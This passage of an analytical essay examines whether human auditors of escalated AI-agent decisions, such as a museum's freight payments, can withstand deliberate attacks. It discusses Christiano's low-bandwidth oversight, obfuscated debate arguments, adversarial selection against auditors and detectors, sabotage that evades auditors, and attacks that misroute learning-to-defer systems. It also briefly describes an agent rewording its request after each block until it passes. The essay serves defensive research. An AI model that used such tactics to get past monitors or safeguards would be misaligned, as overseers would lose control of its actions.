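Nobody notices the telephone number either, unless someone thought to ask for a comparison of all the numbers in the file. The change in the director's tone doesn't show in any ten words. The clause about transport costs matters only if a question connects it with the deposit. If the questions cover the usual points, such as whether the invoice has a number and whether the amount matches the request, every answer may be correct and the payment still goes out. The low-bandwidth design protects the registrar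 from the email, but she misses everything she would have noticed without knowing in advance to look for it. With milder limits, such as paraphrasing the email or attaching a warning to it, she misses much less because she still reads the whole case.

### Knowledge that people cannot spell out

Wei Dai gave the best-known example of what can be lost by splitting a task among people. A bilingual person can translate a French sentence into English but can't fully explain how. The person uses much of that knowledge only when reading the whole sentence, so a group in which nobody reads the whole sentence will translate it worse.

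Christiano accepted this and proposed to keep splitting tasks anyway. After enough rounds, he wrote, the group might know no French and be able to recommend only that someone consult a dictionary. In his view, the important question is whether an overseer this limited can still reason well enough to use outside sources, including human translators, while weighing the risk that a source is unsafe.

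Dai doubted that this would be enough. People's understanding of what a request means, and of how to help someone while leaving that person in control, may be as hard to put into words as their knowledge of French. An overseer without that understanding would take requests too literally and not realise that it had misunderstood them. Dai also argued that consulting outside experts brings back the original dilemma. If the system consults them on large chunks of material, an attack may corrupt them, but if it consults them only on small chunks, it won't get all the knowledge it needs.

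Saunders quoted a more hopeful example from Christiano, who had played three rounds of a game about images. Two debaters disagree about what a picture shows and defend their answers with ever simpler claims, from "it's a cat" to the angle of an ear, until they disagree about one pixel. The judge may look only at that pixel. Christiano believed that the honest debater could win quite easily, which suggests that a group could classify the image even if none of its members sees it. A commenter replied that this works only where people can say what the difference is, and most people can tell two similar-looking faces apart without being able to explain how.

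Auditors rely on this kind of knowledge too. An experienced fraud examiner may distrust a file well before finding anything wrong with it, but a procedure that accepts only answers about ten-word pieces gives the examiner no way to report that suspicion.

### A lookup table in place of the auditor

If an overseer can receive only a finite set of inputs, someone could record the overseer's answer to each one and use the resulting table instead. Saunders concluded that anyone who doubts that a lookup table could do a task, however often the system consults it, should also doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could.

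Christiano had reached the same conclusion and saw an advantage in it. A table of answers to simple questions would be a small "core" of reasoning that researchers could examine before relying on it. But Saunders argued that to produce this core, people would first have to work out explicitly how to reason, so the AI system could no longer accurately be said to learn to reason from humans. He became more nervous about whether the approach would work.

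This is a bigger problem for escalation, where developers send flagged cases to a person largely because a person may cope with something nobody foresaw. A low-bandwidth auditor can still do a little of this, such as reading past a spelling mistake, but ten words leave little room for it. Most of the judgement now rests with whoever wrote the questions and the rules for combining the answers. If they didn't foresee a type of fraud, the auditors can't make up for it.

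### Sound pieces, wrong verdict

One participant in the discussions of Christiano's scheme compared splitting a task to writing a program, and the split can contain mistakes of its own. Christiano gave an example in which both steps look harmless. The group first asks "What does the user want?" and then asks which behaviour is best according to the answer. The second step turns a rough guess about the user's wishes into a goal to pursue without reservation. In the museum, the first answer might be "the sculpture, in time for the opening", and the best behaviour by that standard is to pay whatever anyone demands. Christiano preferred to ask what to do given that the answer is only a best guess, which leaves room to check with the user.

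Eliezer Yudkowsky made a more general objection in an exchange with Christiano published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He compared the scheme to John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese follows written rules to produce sensible replies in it. Yudkowsky wrote that the room as a whole may understand Chinese, but the person inside cannot use that understanding to order the food he likes. Similarly, if a large group understands something that none of its members do, the members' good intentions have no obvious way to affect how the group uses that understanding.

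Christiano agreed that a giant organisation of well-meaning members can go wrong, but he hoped that splitting the work carefully would keep harmful goals from arising in the group. Safety therefore depends as much on the rules for splitting the work as on the people who follow them.

An attacker can exploit the same gap deliberately. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano reported experiments in which two people argued for opposing answers before a human judge. Dishonest debaters sometimes made only true claims that together gave a false impression. The researchers largely dealt with this by letting the honest side dispute whether the claims together supported the answer. In the museum, someone would have to ask whether a numbered invoice and a matching amount are any reason to pay.

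They had no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can build a long argument in which a few steps are false, without either side knowing which ones. The dishonest debater supports the answer with a claim that has about an even chance of being true even if the answer is wrong, then supports that claim in the same way, and so on. The honest debater can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, a judge who checks 20 at random has a 2% chance of finding it.

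Showing each auditor only a small piece of an argument prevents an attacker from overwhelming any one of them, but it gives the attacker a great many places to hide a false step. Barnes and Christiano found that they could construct arguments that hid a false step this way for all the physics questions they were studying, and thought the problem might limit Christiano's amplification scheme as well as debate. Checking every step doesn't necessarily help, because people make mistakes: a judge who wrongly rejects 1% of sound steps would reject about ten in an honest argument of a thousand steps.

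### The cost of splitting

Christiano wanted a method that developers could use without falling behind those who train AI systems less carefully. In a discussion of the low-bandwidth design, another AI safety researcher wrote that it would be nice if it worked but seemed unlikely to be competitive.

The museum's case gives a sense of the extra work. At 500 words a page, the forty pages the agent read come to 20,000 words, or 2,000 pieces of ten words each. If every piece takes 30 seconds, reading the file once takes nearly 17 hours of work, not counting any questions that connect one piece with another. One person could read the whole file in under an hour and a half.

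Christiano's answer was to split gradually. An early round might break a long message into sentences, and a later round might break the sentences into words, with AI systems trained in one round doing the work of the next. This could make the process affordable, but AI systems would then answer nearly all the questions, so a company that wants a human verdict on each escalated case couldn't save labour this way.

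A commenter on *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* suggested using a high-bandwidth system only to design the low-bandwidth one. The high-bandwidth system would then handle far fewer inputs, and so have fewer chances to encounter an attack. Another participant pointed out that if an attack did corrupt the high-bandwidth system, the design it produced might carry the attack to the people who checked that design.

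### Experiments with people

*Solving Math Problems by Relay* tested whether people can solve problems in pieces. Participants worked in ten-minute turns, each continuing where the last had stopped. One participant recalled that a problem about prime numbers had a clear intermediate step, a fast test for primes, which a person could program in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. Many problems don't divide so neatly, and nobody in the relay was trying to mislead the others.

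The nonprofit Ought ran the closest test of split-up judgement, reported in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation* (2020), to learn whether amplification, debate and related approaches are viable. An expert read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, using smaller claims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations against it. Judges who had not read the review each saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. The claim failed if they found any step too weak.

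The researchers analysed 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, using 2,722 judgements. Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. Those who saw the steps did better, but how much better depended on how the researchers combined the estimates, because judges gave very different answers about the same step. With the method that worked best on these data, the judges rejected 24 of the 25 false claims but also 14 of the 24 true ones. If the false claims had been attacks on an auditor, the judges would have caught 96% of the attacks and raised false alarms on 58% of the true claims. With another method, they accepted nine of the false claims and still rejected half of the true ones.

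In eight of those nine cases, the judges had overlooked that key evidence was missing. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The smaller claims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited about its spread. None of them showed that the reviewer was excited because of the politics, and in fact the reviewer admired the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could reply only with quotations, and no quotation showed that evidence was missing.

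Another false claim was that a group of activists were high-school students. The quotations called them "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which could describe either teenagers or immature adults. Other remarks in the review made clear that they were adults, but these were too scattered for a short quotation. Ought suggested that larger arguments with simpler steps, and replies in the second expert's own words, would reduce such errors, but hadn't yet tried these changes.

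The judges had an easier task than Christiano's low-bandwidth overseers, since a single quotation could run to 200 characters, or about 35 words, and a step could contain several. They also faced a fairly mild adversary. The experts chose evidence that favoured false claims, but they didn't test hundreds of versions to see which got past the judges. And the experiment had no comparison group of judges who read a persuasive case in full, so it measures the drawbacks of splitting much better than what splitting prevents.

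Christiano had described a more direct test, in which researchers would pick a simple idea and see whether a group could make decisions without any member encountering it, even when an adversary was trying to expose them to it. He thought this would be easy to run with people. No published experiment appears to have run this test with auditors, so the figure of 100 million safe queries still rests on his intuition.

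## The view that the final check should not rest on a person reading the case

Christiano's low-bandwidth design keeps people as the judges but restricts what each of them sees. A more drastic proposal is to stop asking people to rule on individual cases. A thief gains nothing by forging a customs notice to convince the museum's registrar if the registrar's opinion doesn't decide the payment.

Few people who take this view want to remove humans altogether. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three roles. A person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop monitors the system and steps in when something looks wrong, and a person over the loop sets objectives and reviews overall results. The auditor is in the loop for every escalated case, and the proposal is to move the auditor to one of the other two roles.

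### Repetition

Eric Brandwine, a vice president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, argued for this view in a June 2026 interview with the technology news site The Register. In *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance*, he said that people and AI systems both make mistakes, but that companies are comfortable with human mistakes because those are familiar. He concluded that a human in the loop "isn't necessarily the gold standard".

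Brandwine's main reason was that people get worse with repetition. New staff in an emergency room run to every alarm, but after enough false ones they stop responding. He called this the normalisation of deviance, in which people skip a step, nothing bad happens, and skipping it becomes normal. *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) quotes his prediction that people who repeatedly approve AI agents' actions will do a good job, then an okay job, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job".

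Brandwine was describing inattention rather than attacks, but an attacker can exploit inattention. A thief might send the museum twenty small, harmless freight invoices before the fraudulent one.

His argument rests on experience and analogy, and Amazon has a commercial interest in it. As Hembree points out, the company sells services for running AI agents, which would lose much of their appeal if a person had to approve every action. But according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, Amazon itself added reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes after it lost orders and revenue in an incident involving advice that an AI agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon's two positions are compatible if changes to live software are rare enough for engineers to examine each one properly. However, Last Week in AWS's *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So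 Far)* objected that mandatory peer review needs the people Amazon has been laying off by the thousands.

### Volume

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, turned the shortage of reviewers into a simple model. It covers fields such as patent examination, litigation and peer review, where anyone can submit material, mistakes can do severe harm, and no mechanical test can settle whether a submission is correct. If V is the number of submissions in a period, L the time needed to review one properly, and C the reviewers' available time, then proper review is possible only if

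V × L ≤ C

When reviewers have too many cases for the time available, they skip some or rush them. Naito cites a study of American patent examiners whose promotions cut the hours they had for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less often valid.

Generative AI can make V grow quickly. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. Suppose the load grows by a fraction g each year while capacity stays the same, and that capacity is s times the load at the start. The load reaches capacity after t years, where

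t = ln(s) / ln(1 + g)

An office with twice the review capacity it needs will run out in about 2.6 years if its caseload grows 30% a year. Doubling the staff adds only another 2.6 years. Halving the growth rate to 15% extends the original 2.6 years to about five. Hiring a fixed number of reviewers every year also only delays the problem, because compound growth eventually overtakes steady growth. More accurate AI systems don't necessarily help either. If AI triples the number of applications while better screening halves the error rate, harmful approvals still rise by half.

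Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis, and it fits escalation imperfectly. A patent office has to examine whatever arrives, but a company that runs payment agents can keep its auditors' workload constant by raising the detector's threshold, though it will then miss more attacks. If requests grow by 30% a year and the auditors' hours don't, then after five years the share of requests they can review falls to about 27% of what it was at the start. Outsiders can also deliberately use up those hours by sending many suspicious-looking requests that take little effort to produce.

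Naito proposes keeping human reviewers but limiting what reaches them, without judging its content. Software would estimate the burden of each submission from features it can count, such as pages and patent claims, and the institution would cap its reviewers' total hours. For each submission beyond the normal allowance, the submitter would have to spend a verified person's time, for example by having that person wait. In simulations based on assumed growth rates, this postponed overload by a median of three years.

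### Checking as redoing

Even a reviewer with enough time may have no efficient way to check an AI system's work. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue this about policing. They contrast narrow AI, built for one task, with general-purpose AI, such as the large language models behind chatbots. A narrow tool might estimate the likelihood that two photographs show the same person. The tool has a known error rate, and the officer adds context it lacks, such as whether the suspect was abroad at the time.

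A general-purpose model can write the whole analysis. If it summarises witness statements and leaves out the one that matters, the officer can find the omission only by reading them all. An officer who already knew the right analysis wouldn't need the summary, and one who has to work it out is doing the job the police bought the system to do. Relins and Birks therefore call human-in-the-loop review "conceptually incoherent" for many of these tasks, because it is supposed to provide both the time saved by automation and the safety of human judgement. Reading the model's explanation is no substitute for checking the evidence, since the reasons it gives often differ from what determined its answer.

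The argument is strong for summaries and assessments but weaker where an answer is easier to check than to find. The registrar can phone the lender about the freight company without rereading all forty pages. Even if the auditor redoes every flagged case, escalation still saves labour when the detector flags only a few. But an attacker who can choose the type of case will prefer one with no quick check.

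Relins and Birks want police forces to use narrow tools where these exist, and to pause operational use of general-purpose AI until researchers have tested it on particular policing tasks and an independent regulator has decided that the evidence is good enough. They don't propose AI auditors as the remedy.

### What could replace the auditor's verdict

The museum could refuse every payment that the detector flags. Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code already works largely this way. A thief would then have no reviewer to persuade and would have to get past the detector instead. An employee who thinks the museum owes the money could still arrange the payment outside the agent.

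Another option is to limit what the agent can do. If it can pay only companies on an approved list, and never more than $2,000, an $18,400 transfer to an unknown freight company fails however convincing the paperwork is. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends bounded permissions, automated checks and independent authorisation, so that people can concentrate on the decisions that could have the most impact. Amazon combines narrow permissions with automated guardrails and complete records of what each agent did. Someone still has to decide which companies go on the museum's list, and a thief may try to influence that choice. But the museum makes that choice less often, and can make it before a sculpture is waiting in a warehouse.

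The museum could also make payments reversible, for instance by having its bank hold the money for three days. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) explains that reversibility matters to oversight because asking for approval after doing something irreversible is "notification rather than control". But a holding period helps only if somebody notices the fraud in time, and a competent thief will try to delay its discovery.

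An AI auditor is a second AI system that gives the verdict in place of the human auditor. It could read the entire file within minutes, even for the thousandth request of the day. It could also check every request, so an attack that the detector missed would still face another check.

People would then set the rules and inspect samples. Sampling is good at finding common faults but poor at finding rare attacks. In the earlier example of 100,000 payment requests, 10 of them attacks, the detector flagged 1,008 cases, including 8 of the attacks. A random sample of 1,000 requests would take about as much work to review but have only about a 10% chance of containing any attacks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that oversight of this kind "sees individual harm late", and suggests combining the three roles, with people still approving individual decisions that exceed a certain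 value or affect vulnerable people. That would keep the registrar's verdict for large payments, which are also the most attractive to thieves.

### Who audits the AI auditor

An AI auditor is also a machine-learning system, so its own adversarial robustness is in question. Naito describes a regress: "Verification by a probabilistic system must itself be verified". If people verify the AI auditor's work, their limited hours become the constraint again, and another AI system doing it would need checking too. Naito also assumes that anyone can optimise submissions against an automated judge of content. FAR.AI had the same worry about reward models, and it would apply directly if a developer trained the museum's agent on the AI auditor's verdicts.

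AI auditors can still be useful despite the regress, since nobody can fully verify a human auditor's judgement either. Developers can also retrain an AI auditor on the attacks that fool it, as they can with a detector. FAR.AI's recent results for the best-defended models are encouraging, but they concern refusals, not verdicts on payments.

The more an AI auditor differs from the detector, the more it adds. If both use the same underlying model, an attack that fools one will probably fool the other. And if hundreds of museums rely on the same AI auditor, a thief who finds one successful forgery can use it on all of them. The same forgery is less likely to fool every museum's registrar, because registrars differ in experience and habits.

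Fixed limits avoid this problem because they apply regardless of a case's content. A $2,000 limit blocks an $18,400 deposit however convincing the argument for it, although someone with stolen credentials might be able to change the limit. Such limits have to be crude, so they also block legitimate deposits of that size.

### Refusals and responsibility

Blocking by default shifts some of the harm from the detector's mistakes onto people who have done nothing wrong. For the museum, that may mean a sculpture arrives late, but in public services someone could miss out on help they need. An attacker who wants disruption rather than money could cause refusals by making honest requests look suspicious.

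People need a way to challenge a wrongful refusal, and an appeal usually ends with a person reading the case. A thief can appeal too, and by then the thief has had time to prepare a story for a human reader. So default blocking removes the human auditor completely only if nobody can appeal.

Many people also think a person should answer for each decision. Brandwine separates responsibility from approval, an approach he calls "accountability end to end". Each agent at Amazon has its own identity, and the logs record which person it was acting for. He told The Register that if his agent writes and runs a script that causes an outage, "that's still my responsibility".

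Human approval can obscure responsibility. Naito cites M. C. Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for someone who is blamed for a system they don't really control. According to Hembree, IBM has warned that putting humans in the loop can amount to "liability laundering". Naming an owner, as Amazon does, isn't enough either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that responsibility can't properly rest with a manager who doesn't understand the system and can't change it.

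### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The best-known legal requirement for human oversight is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. It covers systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, including many used in recruitment, education and policing. It probably would not cover an agent that pays a museum's freight bills.

In the current wording, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to:

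- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Human oversight measures under Article 14 of the EU AI Act must be "commensurate with the risks", the system's autonomy and its context. The article requires people to confirm individual results only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify each match before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can exempt policing, migration, border control and asylum from this rule where it considers the rule disproportionate. For other high-risk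 systems, it may be enough for a person to monitor the system and be able to step in. A design that blocks cases automatically and lets nobody reverse the block would be harder to defend.

The reference to automation bias is unusual in a law and may not achieve much. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that a duty to make overseers aware of the bias is difficult to enforce, and that the Act's focus on providers neglects causes in the system's design and the overseer's working conditions. Awareness also requires information. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, found that a company that builds a hiring system on another firm's general-purpose model may not get the technical details it needs, so the employer using the system may struggle to oversee it. Article 14 also does not specifically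 provide for someone trying to deceive the overseer, and an auditor who isn't in the habit of trusting the machine could still believe a forged customs notice.

As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. Most of the Act's rules took effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk requirements, partly because the technical standards were late. The requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Systems already in use by those dates are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, though public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030. According to the European Parliament's updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025), only one of the standards for high-risk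 systems had appeared by October 2026, and it covered quality management rather than human oversight.

### What the two sides disagree about

Defenders of human review also accept that a recorded approval proves little. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for reviewers who lack the time, evidence or authority to stop anything. It proposes testing whether reviewers have real power rather than removing them.

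Much of the remaining disagreement is about why reviewers get worse. Brandwine attributes the decline to "the human condition", which no interface will change. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) agrees that overseeing agents wears people down but blames the way developers build the agents, and argues that developers should design agents around what people need to oversee them well. It adds that poor oversight may feed back into training and become worse. Researchers could help settle the disagreement by giving auditors a manageable number of cases and good tools, slipping in realistic attacks over several months, and seeing whether the catch rate still falls.

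The two sides also make different assumptions about robustness. Replacing the registrar with an AI auditor makes sense only if the AI auditor withstands attacks designed for it better than the registrar withstands attacks designed for a person. Evidence that people tire, or that AI systems can be fooled, doesn't show which of the two holds up better.

Some kinds of cases take more work to check than others, so neither side is likely to be right about all of them. A call to the lender may resolve the question about the freight deposit in five minutes, while an officer with a summary of 300 witness statements may have no quick way to check it.

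## How adversarial selection changes an auditor's error rate

Simple probability shows how much an adversary's choice of which attacks to send matters, and when the museum would do better to refuse every payment its detector flags.

### The chance that an attack succeeds

Let x be a particular attack, such as one version of the forged freight invoice. Let d(x) be the probability that the detector flags it, and s(x) the probability that the auditor then blocks it. The attack fails only if both things happen, so it succeeds with probability

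1 − d(x)s(x)

If the museum blocked every flagged payment without asking anyone, the attack would succeed only when the detector missed it, with probability

1 − d(x)

The difference between the two is

d(x)(1 − s(x))

The human stage adds the risk that the detector flags an attack and the auditor then releases it. The probability of this can't be negative, so at a given detector threshold, an auditor never stops more attacks than blocking every flagged payment would. Auditors are useful because they release legitimate payments that the detector flagged by mistake.

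The museum can use that benefit to set a lower threshold, as in the earlier example where the registrar had to block about 74% of flagged attacks to break even. In general, if automatic blocking stops a share d₁ of attacks and the lower threshold for escalation flags a share d₂, escalation stops more attacks than automatic blocking only when the auditor blocks more than d₁/d₂ of the flagged attacks.

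An adversary looks for the x that minimizes d(x)s(x). The three attacks below illustrate this for the museum, using invented figures.

| Attack | Detector flags it | Auditor blocks it if flagged | Success with an auditor | Success if the museum blocks everything flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy forgery | 95% | 90% | 14.5% | 5% |
| Invoice made to look routine to the detector | 30% | 90% | 73% | 70% |
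| Elaborate story written for a human reader | 90% | 30% | 73% | 10% |

If the museum escalates flagged cases to an auditor, the thief can use a routine-looking invoice or an elaborate story equally well. The elaborate story would be almost useless if the museum blocked everything flagged, so adding an auditor gives the thief a second way in without closing the first.

An attack that got past the detector 70% of the time and past the auditor in 70% of escalated cases would do better still, succeeding 91% of the time. Whether such an attack exists depends on how similar the detector's weaknesses are to the auditor's. If the same tactics fool both, the thief doesn't have to trade one off against the other. But a tearful plea, for example, may move the registrar and also raise the detector's score, so the thief would have to compromise.

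### What an average catch rate hides

A test of auditors normally produces an average catch rate. Suppose someone tests the registrar on 20 kinds of forged invoice. She catches 16 of them 95% of the time and the other four only 20% of the time, so her average is 80%.

A thief who picks one of the 20 at random faces a catch rate of 80%. A thief who knows which four are hard for the registrar faces 20%. One who can only guess, and who picks a hard one half the time, faces about 58%. The registrar is equally skilled in all three cases. The test accurately measured the catch rate for typical forgeries, but that rate doesn't apply to a thief who picks hard ones more often than chance.

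Her past record can mislead in the same way. While thieves are still experimenting, they send bad forgeries along with good ones, and her catch rate looks high. It drops once they learn which forgeries get past her.

How much adversarial selection lowers an auditor's detection rate depends on how well the adversary can predict what the auditor will miss. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that human auditors were little better than chance at telling sabotaged research from honest research. No auditor identified the flaw in either of the two attacks the adversary had rated hardest to catch. This suggests that an adversary can predict what auditors will miss, but two attacks are too small a sample to settle the matter.

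### A million cases

A larger invented example shows how a drop in the catch rate affects the whole system. Of 1,000,000 cases, 1,000 are attacks. The detector flags 90% of the attacks and 1% of the ordinary cases, so the auditors receive 900 attacks and 9,990 ordinary cases. Attacks make up 8.3% of these 10,890 cases.

At first, the auditors catch 80% of the attacks they see and wrongly block 5% of the ordinary cases. Then adversaries learn to select attacks the auditors are more likely to miss, and the catch rate falls to 30% while everything else stays the same.

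| | Auditors catch 80% | Auditors catch 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged attacks blocked | 720 | 270 |
| Flagged attacks released | 180 | 630 |
| Attacks that succeed, including 100 the detector missed | 280 | 730 |
| Flagged ordinary cases released | about 9,490 | about 9,490 |

If the company blocked everything flagged, 100 attacks would succeed and all 9,990 flagged ordinary cases would stay blocked. Which policy is better depends on what a released attack costs compared with the value of releasing an ordinary case. Call these C and V. Escalation beats blocking if the value of the ordinary cases released exceeds the cost of the attacks released, which means

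C/V < ordinary cases released / attacks released

Before the adversaries adapted, the catch rate was 80% and the limit was 9,490/180, or about 53. Escalation was therefore worthwhile as long as the harm from a released attack was less than about 53 times the value of a released ordinary case. After they adapted, the catch rate fell to 30% and the limit to 9,490/630, or about 15. Neither limit accounts for the cost of the auditors' time, which would lower both.

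In the freight deposit example, if wrongly holding up an honest deposit costs a museum $500 in storage and staff time, losing $18,400 to a thief costs about 37 times as much. At that ratio, escalation is the better policy when auditors catch 80% of attacks and the worse one when they catch 30%. A museum that correctly chose escalation after testing its auditors could therefore have the worse policy a few months later if their catch rate fell.

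### What moves the break-even point

The limit on C/V is easier to understand in two parts. If f is the auditors' false alarm rate and s their catch rate on flagged attacks, then

C/V < (flagged ordinary cases / flagged attacks) × (1 − f)/(1 − s)

In the example, there are 11.1 flagged ordinary cases for every flagged attack. If the auditors released everything, f and s would both be zero and the limit would be 11.1. At a catch rate of 30%, the auditors raise the limit only to about 15, so by this measure they are not much better than auditors who release every case.

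Telling auditors to be more suspicious after losses does little to improve the trade-off between stopping attacks and holding up ordinary cases. To improve it, auditors have to get better at telling the two apart. Suppose they start blocking 60% of attacks, twice as many as before, but also 40% of ordinary cases. They release 360 attacks instead of 630, but they hold up about 4,000 ordinary cases instead of 500, and the limit rises only from about 15 to about 17.

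Besides making each attack harder to recognise, selection can increase the number of attacks, which is the first part of the formula. Adversaries use a method that works 73% of the time more than one that works 28% of the time. If the number of attacks doubles and the auditors still catch 30%, the limit halves to about 7.5.

The damage can also be smaller than the catch rate alone suggests, because a well-made forgery may take weeks of work and a thief may be able to send only a few.

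### Repeated attempts

So far the thief has had one try with each attack. If the registrar misses 20% of the attacks she sees, and a thief makes n independent attempts that all reach her, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.8ⁿ

The thief's chance of at least one success is about even after three attempts and about 89% after ten. If the detector also misses 10% of attacks, as in the example with a million cases, the chance after ten attempts rises to about 96%. To keep the chance of any release below 10% over ten attempts, the registrar would have to catch about 99% of attacks.

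Ten attempts on one registrar are unlikely to be independent, because she will remember the freight company's name. Attempts on ten registrars at ten different museums are closer to independent. The thief can send each registrar the same invoice and needs only one to pay.

It also matters why the registrar misses 20% of forgeries. If she is equally likely to miss any forgery, for instance because her attention wanders, the thief gains nothing from experience, and each new attempt has the same 20% chance of success. But if she always misses one kind of forgery in five and never misses the others, the thief can learn from her verdicts. Resending a failed forgery is then pointless, but ten forgeries of randomly chosen kinds have an 89% chance of including one that works. The thief can keep reusing that one, so her miss rate on his later attempts is 100%. Adversaries usually learn which cases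 to select from verdicts like these.

The museum's own agent can run the same search without intending to deceive, by rewording its explanation after each block and asking again until a request goes through.

Retrying is much less effective when a failed attempt has consequences. Suppose that each time the museum blocks a request, it has an even chance of recognising the sender and refusing all further requests. A thief with a 20% chance of success per attempt and unlimited patience will then succeed a third of the time, instead of almost certainly.

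### Attacks on the routing

An adversary can also influence who decides a case. This has received the most attention in research on learning to defer, where a system learns which cases to answer itself and which to pass to an expert.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, worked out the best rule when every mistake is equally costly and consulting the expert is free. The system should defer on a case x when

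max P(Y = y | x) ≤ P(M = Y | x)

The left side is the probability that the system's best guess is right, and the right side is the probability that the expert's answer, M, is right. Y is the correct answer, and y runs over the possible answers. If the detector assigns a 75% probability to a deposit being honest and the registrar gets 85% of such cases right, the registrar should decide.

The system must learn both probabilities from past cases. Mozannar and Sontag assume the cases are independent samples from a single distribution, and they judge the rule by its average error on that distribution. This assumption is normal in machine learning but fails when somebody picks the cases. If a thief has designed a deposit to deceive the registrar, her chance of judging it correctly may be 30%, but the system still uses the 85% from her record and sends her the case.

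An expert's reliability can also change over time. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou and Wynn (2026) point out that most earlier work treats it as fixed, although fatigue and cognitive biases make it vary. Their system takes the expert's recent results into account when deciding whether to defer, and it outperformed earlier methods on image classification, medical diagnosis and hate speech tasks. It might detect that a registrar has begun to do badly, but only after someone has found out which of her verdicts were wrong, which may take months if a fraud is well made.

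A more direct attack alters the case so that the system misroutes it. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, studied systems in which the classifier and experts are fixed and only the router, which assigns cases to them, learns. They changed images slightly to disrupt the assignment, and assumed the changes didn't affect the experts' answers. The attack could therefore work without deceiving any expert, by sending the image to one who was likely to get it wrong.

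They also considered why someone might steer cases to a particular expert. The expert may be known to be weak, or may be the attacker's partner and receive a fee for each case. The attacker might also want to send one expert too many cases.

A follow-up by Montreuil, Yu and colleagues (2025), *Adversarial Robustness in One-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, covers systems that learn to answer and to route at the same time. In these systems, a single alteration can change the answer, the routing or both. It can keep a case from a reliable expert, or send an expert a case the system would have answered correctly by itself.

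The table gives the accuracy of both kinds of system on standard sets of small photographs. The general attack is designed to do as much harm as possible. The steered attack has a specific target, which was the weak expert in the first study and a randomly chosen outcome in the follow-up.

| System | No attack | General attack | Steered attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router trained separately | 72.8% | 17.2% | 13.4% |
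| Router trained separately, with defence | 67.0% | 49.8% | 64.8% |
| Router and classifier trained together | 82.7% | 27.5% | 19.8% |
| Router and classifier trained together, with defence | 75.6% | 52.0% | 68.7% |

The defence penalises the system during training when small changes to an input change its scores a lot. It restored much of the lost accuracy but lowered accuracy by six or seven percentage points when nobody was attacking. The drop was smaller on images of skin conditions, where the defended version of the jointly trained system lost less than two points without an attack. Under the general attack, it scored 71.1%, compared with 30.8% for the undefended version.

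These experiments show that routing can fail badly even when the experts are sound. They are weaker evidence of how often it would fail in a real workplace, because the attacks used detailed knowledge of the router to calculate the most damaging changes, and the experts were either simulated or image classifiers.

A thief may have cruder ways to influence routing. Suppose a company has three auditors who catch 90%, 80% and 40% of attacks. If it assigns cases at random, the average catch rate is 70%. If a thief can arrange for a case to reach the third auditor, perhaps by writing it in a language only that auditor reads, the catch rate is 40%. The formula for success becomes

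1 − d(x) Σ pⱼ(x)sⱼ(x)

Here pⱼ(x) is the probability that a flagged attack goes to auditor j, and sⱼ(x) is that auditor's catch rate for it. A thief can now try to influence whether the detector flags the case, which auditor receives it, and how that auditor judges it.

Some thieves would prefer to reach a human. Suppose the museum blocks every payment that scores above 0.95 and escalates those between 0.7 and 0.95. A thief who has a good story but can't get a payment's score below 0.7 will aim for the middle range, where an auditor will hear the story.

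### Verdicts as training data

Wrong verdicts do further damage when developers retrain the detector on them. Research on malicious software shows that correct verdicts are very useful for retraining.

Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2015), in *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection*, tested a detector on 1.1 million files that people submitted over two and a half years to VirusTotal, a website that scans files for malware. They retrained the detector every week. At a false alarm rate of 0.5%, it caught 72% of malicious files without reviewers, 77% with ten expert reviews a day, and 89% with 80 a day.

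So few reviews helped so much because the system sent reviewers only files that existing antivirus products had missed, choosing the most suspicious ones that it could not label automatically. Escalation sends auditors similar cases, so a company that blocks everything flagged loses the corrections auditors would provide.

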